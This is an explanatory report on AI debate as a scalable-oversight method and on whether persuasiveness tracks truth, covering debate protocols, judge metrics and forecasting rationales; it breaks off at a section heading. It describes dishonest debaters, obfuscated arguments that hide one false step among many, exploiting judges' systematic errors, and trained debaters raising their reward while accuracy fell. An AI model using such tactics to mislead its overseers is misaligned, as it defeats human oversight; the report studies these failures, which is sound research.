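# Does persuading a judge show that an argument is correct? Evidence from AI debate and forecasting

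## What it means to use persuasion as a measure of correctness

Using persuasion as a measure of correctness means treating an argument's success in convincing someone as a sign that its conclusion is true. Two fields use this method explicitly. In AI safety, researchers have AI models debate an answer and use the verdict of a human or a weaker model as its label. In forecasting, readers compare the written reasons forecasters give for their probabilities and lean towards the forecaster whose reasons seem better. Both practices assume that correct arguments convince more often than incorrect ones.

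In this report, the judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides which answer to accept or how far to change a belief. An argument is persuasive to the extent that it shifts the judge toward its conclusion. An answer is correct if it is true by a standard the judge does not control, such as an answer key, a test suite or an observed outcome.

### Two cases

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a judge gets a comprehension question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but never sees the story. Two language models that can see the story each defend one answer for three rounds. They may quote from the story, and a tool marks whether each quotation really occurs there. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

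The forecasting case has only one arguer. An intelligence analyst estimates how likely a geopolitical event is and attaches a memo explaining the reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of a tournament in which people submitted probabilities for world events, often with a written explanation, or rationale. The reader of such a memo can accept the analyst's estimate, reject it, or move part of the way towards it.

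### Why rely on persuasion at all

Researchers usually use persuasion as a measure of correctness because they have no better check. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that a human can perform, tasks that a human cannot perform but can recognise as done well, and tasks where even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to find. It proposes debate for the last kind.

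Sometimes checking an answer is possible but too expensive or too slow to be useful. Training a model can require many verdicts, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that labels from human experts are expensive and that developers typically collect them offline, so the labels lag behind the model as it trains. A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, but by then the reader no longer needs it.

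To measure whether persuasive arguments tend to be correct, an experimenter needs questions with known answers, but nobody needs persuasion to settle those questions. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised a similar worry in Quanta Magazine. She said that the early debate tests used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, which many real questions lack. Applying the results to open questions assumes that they also hold there.

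### The procedures

In a **debate**, two arguers take opposing sides and a judge decides between them. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In Khan and colleagues' version, both debaters write at the same time in each round and see only the earlier rounds, so neither gets the last word.

In **consultancy**, a single arguer, the consultant, defends one answer without an opponent. In many versions, the judge can ask questions. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to see what an opponent adds. The experimenter assigns the consultant's answer and usually runs each question twice, once with the correct answer and once with the incorrect one, so that half of the consultants argue for a false answer.

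Assigned consultancy is such a harsh condition that it is probably a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also report **open consultancy**, in which the arguer picks its own side. They approximated it by keeping only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In open consultancy, the consultants defended the correct answer on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions that combined text and images.

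In **proposer-critic debate**, one model, the proposer, produces an answer, a second model assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the critic's reward is one minus the proposer's. If six of eight judge votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In two-sided debate exactly one of two answers is correct, whereas the share of correct answers in proposer-critic debate depends on how good the proposer is, which affects how to interpret the results.

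### Measuring persuasiveness

The simplest measure in a debate is the **win rate**, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. If the judge sides with the first debater on $W_1$ out of $N$ questions, that debater's win rate is

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_1}{N}$$

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues make the debaters swap sides and average the two results. A debater whose average is above one half is the more persuasive of the two.

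To compare many debaters at once, they convert win rates into an **Elo rating**, the scale that chess players use. Ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ predict the averaged win rate as

$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Neither measure requires an answer key, so developers can optimise for them on questions whose answers nobody can check. For the same reason, neither measure shows whether a debater won by making false claims.

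When a judge rules on a single answer, persuasion is measured by the **acceptance rate**, the share of answers the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tracks this rate while a small model trains against a model judge. In one case, the stronger judge accepted a fluent solution whose last line added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Two further measures record degrees of persuasion. A reader can give a rationale a **rating** for quality or helpfulness, or an experimenter can measure **belief change** by asking for the judge's view before and after the argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, stated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and answered again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.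 Without the first set of answers, 57.6% would look only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Measuring correctness

**Judge accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. For debate, Khan and colleagues compute it with two copies of the same model as debaters, so that a difference in skill cannot decide the result.

A judge's accuracy is misleading when correct answers are common. The strongest debater that Elasky and colleagues used on programming problems solves about 74% of them unaided. A judge who accepted every answer from a proposer with that success rate would be about 74% accurate without detecting any errors. It helps to report the **false acceptance rate** separately, which is the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts. In training, accepting a wrong answer is arguably worse than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the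 model for the error rather than only withholding a reward.

Two summary measures guard against the same problem. Let $TP$ be the number of correct answers accepted, $FN$ correct answers rejected, $FP$ incorrect answers accepted and $TN$ incorrect answers rejected. If the judge accepts $A$ answers in total and rejects $R$, and $C$ of all the answers are correct and $I$ are incorrect, the **Matthews correlation** is

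$$\frac{TP\times TN-FN\times FP}{\sqrt{A\,R\,C\,I}}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Kenton and colleagues chose it for their 2026 training experiments because it uses all four counts and is less distorted than accuracy when one class dominates. **Macro-F1**, which Elasky and colleagues prefer, is the unweighted average of a score for each class of answer. The score is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ for correct answers and $2TN/(2TN+FP+FN)$ for incorrect ones.

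Forecasts need something else, since a probability of 0.8 is neither correct nor incorrect by itself. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{BS}=(\text{forecast}-\text{outcome})^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Because some questions are harder than others, Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast's score with the score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts from other people. A reader could then try to judge from the rationale whether the forecaster did better than that median.

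### When being convinced is evidence

All of this comes down to one ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that an argument is correct once it has convinced the judge:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{convinced})}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid\text{convinced})}=\frac{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{incorrect})}\times\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}$$

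The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, being convinced raises the odds that the argument is correct. If it equals 1, the odds don't change, and if it is below 1, they fall.

A hypothetical judge reads 100 arguments, 50 of them correct, and accepts 40 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones. The acceptance rates are 0.8 for correct arguments and 0.3 for incorrect ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, and 40 of the 55 accepted arguments are correct. In a second case, the incorrect arguments are more convincing, and the judge accepts 40 of those as well.

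| Measure | 15 incorrect arguments accepted | 40 incorrect arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 55% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.50 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.7 | 1 |
| Share of accepted arguments that are correct | 73% | 50% |

The judge's approval no longer gives any information about whether an argument is correct, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate would conclude that the arguments had improved.

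The second factor, the odds before anyone argues, can hide the same failure. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that the judge in open consultancy was about equally convinced whether or not the consultant had picked the correct answer, so the likelihood ratio was near 1. Yet those consultants picked the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, so roughly 88% of the answers their judge accepted would be correct too, even though the judge's approval adds almost no evidence of correctness.

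In a two-sided debate, one side is correct and the other is incorrect, so a judge with accuracy $\alpha$ has a likelihood ratio of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 76% accuracy, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.

Ratios can be much smaller. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to check answers to questions about images. Without explanations, the judges accepted on average 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.33. When a plain explanation accompanied the same answers, acceptance rose to 87.4% and 70.3%, and the ratio fell to 1.24. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which hides how much more lenient the judges became towards correct and incorrect answers alike. A rejection also became stronger evidence of error,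 because the judges rejected incorrect answers 1.8 times as often as correct ones without explanations and 2.4 times as often with them.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether persuasion tracks truth may be asking any of three questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

**Is the more persuasive side right in a given dispute?** Answering this means applying the likelihood ratio to a single verdict. Because the ratio is an average, it supports only the conclusion that the winner is probably right. A judge with a ratio of 3 still picks the wrong side in a quarter of debates, and the errors may cluster on particular kinds of question.

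**Do more persuasive arguers make judges more accurate on average?** Here the comparison runs across arguers. Khan and colleagues give each model two Elo ratings, $E^C$ for when it defends correct answers and $E^I$ for when it defends incorrect ones. In a debate between two copies of the model, the predicted accuracy of the judge is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400}}$$

so everything depends on the gap between the ratings. If a better arguer gains 100 points on both, it is more persuasive and the judge is no more accurate. Accuracy rises only if skill helps the correct side more. In their experiments it did so in debate, while in consultancy greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, so the answer can change with the procedure even when the story, the models and the judge stay the same.

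A likelihood ratio describes a judge together with a particular set of arguments, so it may not hold after a debater is trained to persuade, because training changes the arguments. Khan and colleagues applied a mild form of selection without altering the debater. They sampled up to 16 arguments and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most convincing. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained the debater itself by reinforcement learning, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. When the trained model argued alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation fell. With a critic arguing against it, the correlation held up for much longer, although in preliminary runs without a word limit the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

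## Why correct arguments might be easier to defend

Persuading a judge is evidence that an argument is correct only if correct arguments have some advantage over incorrect ones. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth, because the opponent can expose anything else. Two debaters trained against each other might then reach a Nash equilibrium where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

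### How a dispute narrows to one claim

At the start of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. (Most experiments instead assign the sides so that someone has to defend a false answer.) The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things.

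Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement responds to the one before it, instead of listing every advantage of each place. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from the end of that path only if both debaters chose their best available move at every turn.

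The same paper gives a more exact, numerical example of this narrowing. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers a range contains. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to say how many of them are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong. In a small version, Alice says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18.

| Range Bob challenges | Alice's count | True count |
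|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

Alice can choose which half to put the extra prime in, but she can't get rid of it, because her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total. After six splits, she is committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge, who has only checked additions so far, divides 51 by 3 and rules against her. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of a billion numbers takes about thirty.

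Alice loses because she is held to her first answer. In another experiment in the same paper, an honest program and a lying one debated which handwritten digit was in a picture, revealing six of its pixels to a classifier. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar won if the classifier picked any wrong digit.

### What the complexity analogy proves

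Irving and colleagues generalise the prime game by replacing the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If $H$ answers questions alone, it can handle the problems in the class P. If a powerful model proposes a solution $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the pair can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Adding an opponent who replies with $y$ gives

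$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

which means that Alice has an opening statement $x$ on question $q$ for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

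So a judge can in principle settle questions far beyond its own ability. But the theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes. It also guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that a person reading English prose is one. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and leave the question of human judges to experiments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) proposes rating the design of a debate by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, a standard that also applies to imperfect judges.

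### What the argument needs

Outside the theorem, the truth has an advantage only under certain conditions:

- The debaters are about equally skilled.
- The honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, and show it to the judge, at a reasonable cost.
- The judge can check the last step.
- The judge's errors are not systematic, so a debater can't learn to steer towards them.

Irving and colleagues concede that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Having a model debate a copy of itself keeps the two sides equal, but it doesn't guarantee that either stays good at catching lies. They describe a possible cycle in which both copies learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. A copy that goes back to lying can then win for a while.

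The last step of a debate can be hard to judge even when it is short. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, and the judge has to decide whether it follows from its premises without understanding many of the terms. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and some evidence supports that unease. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on synthetic logic puzzles in which their strongest judge model had ruled wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

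### Obfuscated arguments

The requirement that someone can find the flaw has caused the most trouble in theory. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used a word vaguely and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The new rules exposed changes of meaning by letting the opponent cross-examine the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word came up. But the researchers found no rule to stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

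They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion $F$, the debater picks a claim $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the first is false, and the second is true because logicians count a conditional with a false premise as true. The opponent knows that $F$ is false but can't tell which assertion to attack without knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater then supports each assertion in the same way, using a new 50–50 claim each time. That gives four assertions, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, still with only one false.

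A judge who has time to check 50 of the steps will miss the false one 95% of the time, whereas a correct argument of the same length will always pass. Finding no error therefore favors the argument being correct by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence. To get a ratio of 10, the judge would have to check 922 steps. The honest debater can't help much, because they can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

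A judge might find those conditionals suspicious, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart because honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the tree filled in. The final step the two sides disagreed about most was one that one side put at roughly 100% and the other at 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. A physics expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument is going wrong. That experience gives the expert a good reason to believe it, but it is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

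Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, debate can establish only answers in the class MA. These answers have written proofs that are short enough for a debater to produce and that a checker can verify using some randomness. This falls well short of the original hope for PSPACE, where the full argument could be exponentially long.

### Two protocols that try to restore the advantage

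*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

In the simplest version, which the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step and says it is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The computation might be a review of research on caffeine and learning, where some steps, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws, would call for human judgement. The first debater predicts what a person would say at each of those steps, and a person has to answer only if the opponent disputes the prediction. If the computation takes $T$ steps,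 the honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more than $T$ steps, and the number of questions to a human stays constant as $T$ grows.

Under the original debate proposal, a dishonest debater simulating a random process could also choose the noise so that each step looked plausible but the overall result was extremely unlikely. Under the new rules, the debater has to state a probability for each random outcome, and the two debaters then draw the outcome together using a coin-flipping procedure.

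In this model, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie. The proof assumes that the computation breaks down into steps that people can judge, and that a debater can write out all of them. But an AI model that has learned shortcuts from huge amounts of data may reach an answer in a few steps even when the version a person could check is impossibly long. The natural remedy is to expand only the steps that the opponent challenges, but this makes obfuscation possible again. The first debater can fill the short version with confident answers to subquestions that neither debater can solve, so the opponent doesn't know which one to challenge.

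The 2024 post considers letting the opponent test the first debater with a similar subquestion whose answer the opponent secretly knows. If the disputed subquestions concern the factors of a huge number, the opponent can multiply two large primes and see whether the first debater admits it can't factor the product. This doesn't work for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, because making up a question along with its answer is as hard as solving one from scratch.

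The same three researchers then proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks the subclaim where the estimate looks most wrong, and the debate continues there until it reaches a claim simple enough to check. The prover earns its reward from the estimator's errors. If the estimate is $p$ and the truth is $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false), a prover who bets that the estimate is too low gains in proportion to $y-p$.

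In the 1,024-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 1,023/1,024. The average of $y-p$ over the steps is then zero, so a prover that can't locate the false step can't expect to gain by challenging any step. The estimator doesn't need to identify the false step either. It only needs to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often such claims are true.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the guarantee. The claim must have a proof that ends in checkable statements after a manageable number of splits. The estimator must respond to the prover's strategy as well as possible. The argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the verdict on the main claim.

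Stability is a demanding assumption. Suppose a conclusion needs all 1,024 steps of an argument, and the estimator gives each step a probability of 1,023/1,024. Treating the steps as independent gives the conclusion a probability of about 37%, even if every step is true. An honest prover would have to look for another argument whose conclusion stays probable despite small doubts about its steps, and some true claims may not have one. The protocol makes it harder to win with an obfuscated argument, but it also stops honest provers from relying on long chains of reasoning.

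Guan and Hou also tried to train language models with the protocol. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. The two debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, and more capable models checked the final claims. The estimator trained on its Brier score, while the prover received rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. Neither improved reliably. In the runs with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

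Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions broke down in training, and that the cause is structural and not just a matter of scale. The first conclusion fits their results, but the second is harder to accept because the models were small and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. The debates were also too shallow to contain the long arguments that the protocol is meant to handle, and Guan and Hou didn't test it against hidden flaws. They say that their results don't refute the protocol. But its guarantee depends on good play, so it is of little use if training doesn't produce good play, as happened in these runs.

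### When the judge's errors are systematic

All of these protocols end with a judge checking something, and real judges make mistakes. How much this matters depends on whether a debater can predict the mistakes. Suppose a judge rules wrongly on 10% of final claims. If the errors are random, an honest debater still wins 90% of the time, and a majority vote of three such judges is wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent. Now suppose the judge is always wrong about one recognisable kind of claim, which makes up 10% of claims. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate towards any of 20 unrelated final claims has an 88% chance of finding at least one of that kind. A majority vote wouldn't help if all three judges were wrong about the same kind of claim.

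Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, as summarised by Carro and colleagues, that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk. A jury whose members share a bias would not, because the majority would repeat the error. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a protocol needs to hold up for every claim an adversary could steer the debate to. A judge who is right 95% of the time on typical claims may still not meet that requirement.

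Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. They suggested, among other remedies, a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, but this helps only to the extent that the judges don't share the bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided in 121 of 196 trials with the debater who used a biased argument. Juries of models have a similar weakness. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

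*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a procedure that asks judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, so they can express uncertainty. Debate can stay useful even when it fails to settle some questions, if judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways that a debater could exploit.

### Older arguments about persuasion and truth

Economists, psychologists and essayists asked when persuasion leads to the truth long before anyone proposed AI debate. In Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the interested parties can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose. For example, sellers might be able to prove how well their products scored on a durability test. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average score, every seller with an above-average score will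 reveal it. Buyers will then infer that the remaining sellers scored below average, so the better of those will reveal their scores too, and so on until only the worst have any reason to stay silent.

A buyer can learn the truth from a single biased source if the buyer is sceptical and knows what the seller wants and could have shown. Milgrom and Roberts found that for a less sophisticated buyer, competition between sources isn't generally enough, though it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters' interests are completely opposed because debate is zero-sum. Whether the judge can verify what they disclose depends on the debate's design. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't be a lie, and compare debate without such evidence to arguing about a coin flip that nobody shows. Disclosure theory also leaves out obfuscation,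 since an honest debater who can't locate the flaw in an opponent's argument has nothing to disclose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, considered the same situation from the listener's side in his 2007 essay "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?" A clever salesman wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things, but he chooses which ones to say. Suppose that there are ten possible marks, each of which appears on 60% of boxes with a diamond and 40% of empty ones, and that he mentions three marks that this box has. Each of these marks multiplies the odds of a diamond by 1.5, so if the listener considers only these three, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.4. But if the salesman would have mentioned every mark he could find, the other seven must be missing, and each missing mark multiplies the odds by two thirds. All ten together multiply the odds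 by about 0.2, so the salesman's true statements, which seemed to favour a diamond, are fairly strong evidence against one.

To make this correction, the listener has to know how many marks there could have been and how the salesman chose what to say. A second salesman, paid to argue that the box is empty, would point out the seven missing marks, and the listener could then count the marks. This is the strongest reason to prefer debate to consultancy, and it doesn't depend on either arguer being honest.

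The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis asked when one group member with the right answer can convince the rest. In their 1986 paper, *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, they gave four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to solve it within that system.
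3. Members who are wrong understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

On mathematical problems, which come close to meeting all four conditions, they found that one correct member was usually enough for the group to get the right answer, a pattern they called "truth wins". Many questions of taste or policy don't meet the first condition. The third isn't met when a judge overlooks a flaw that someone has already pointed out. The fourth isn't met when an argument is obfuscated, because the honest debater knows the answer but can't demonstrate it.

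Carro and colleagues found a case in which judges gave up correct views more often than incorrect ones. They gave model judges correct or incorrect prior beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and had panels of them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who held the correct view gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held the incorrect view adopted the correct one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% giving up the correct view and 27.8% adopting it. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, but also note that the models may have held the incorrect beliefs they were given more firmly.

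In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, with careful and charitable participants, it works better for the side that is right. He contrasts it with symmetric weapons such as violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for whoever uses them. He argues that debate is worth the effort even though it changes minds slowly, because a society that relies on symmetric weapons will end up with whatever view has the most power behind it.

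"Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013) gives many readers nearly the opposite advice. Alexander recalls reading unorthodox theories of ancient history and finding them convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field (a likelihood ratio of 1, in the previous section's terms), and that he would do better to accept what most historians believe.

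The two essays are compatible if the advantage of correct arguments depends on the reader. Someone who can check a proof has reason to change their mind when they find it valid, but a reader who finds every new book about the Bronze Age convincing should probably keep trusting the historians.

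## Debates in which only the debaters can read the evidence

In many AI debate experiments, including the one by Khan and colleagues described earlier, the debaters argue about a story that the judge can't read. Researchers using this hidden-evidence setting found their first clear signs that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. The experiments from before 2025 used models that are far behind newer ones, so their percentages are out of date, but it is still useful to work out what the judges gained from the debates.

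### The reading task

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its creators let some people read without a time limit and gave others only 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept questions that all of the untimed readers and fewer than half of the timed readers answered correctly, so each question has a clear answer that takes some reading to find. Of the four options, they kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.

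The stories are fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so general knowledge is of little use to a judge. The hidden story stands in for expertise, because the debaters know something the judge doesn't, while the experimenter still has an answer key. But a future model might also reason better than its judge, which hiding a text doesn't simulate.

The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations, since a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise make up a different story. Khan and colleagues' tool verifies a quotation only if it matches the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. It can't show that a debater has taken a sentence out of context, or that a more important sentence comes two pages later.

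### Written arguments that didn't help

The first tests on QuALITY only partly hid the evidence. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers in up to 500 characters, supporting each argument with one to three short excerpts from the passage. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the whole passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and some saw the passage, the excerpts and the arguments.

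The judges were least accurate when they saw only the passage and most accurate when they also saw the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, and those who reported reading them did no better than those who reported ignoring them.

One possible reason was that the two arguments never responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this by having a second set of writers attack the original arguments. This time 16 judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Without arguments, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. With arguments and counter-arguments, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. When the researchers changed the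 scoring so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the error rate was about 13% with or without arguments. No difference between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10. Arguments for correct answers scored higher than those for incorrect ones, but judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who didn't. In these experiments, both groups had the same excerpts and the same access to the passage, so an argument could help only by explaining evidence that the judge already had.

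### Human debaters and human consultants

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story at all. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. The two debaters made simultaneous opening statements, then took turns with the judge. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant had twice as much space. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

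| Arguers | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human arguers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). However, the format wasn't the only difference, because the team started running consultancies in June 2023, four months after the first debates, and the participants changed over that time. The statistical test also treats every session as independent, although some questions and stories appeared more than once. Robustness checks supported the result, but the evidence for an advantage of this size is still modest.

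The judges' scores give a less flattering picture than their accuracy. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability of $p$ after choosing to continue $t$ times scored

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

Under this rule, a judge who stopped at once and reported 50% would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debate, −1.24 in human consultancy, and −1.16 and −1.20 in the two GPT-4 conditions. Only judges in human debate did better on average than if they had stopped at once. Judges in the other conditions did worse because they took too many rounds and were too often confident in the wrong answer.

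When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate gave no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. Judges were wrong only 13% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. They were wrong more often, 26% of the time, when GPT-4 defended the right answer. An opponent is most useful against someone who could otherwise mislead the judge, which GPT-4 usually could not do.

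### Debates with a single round

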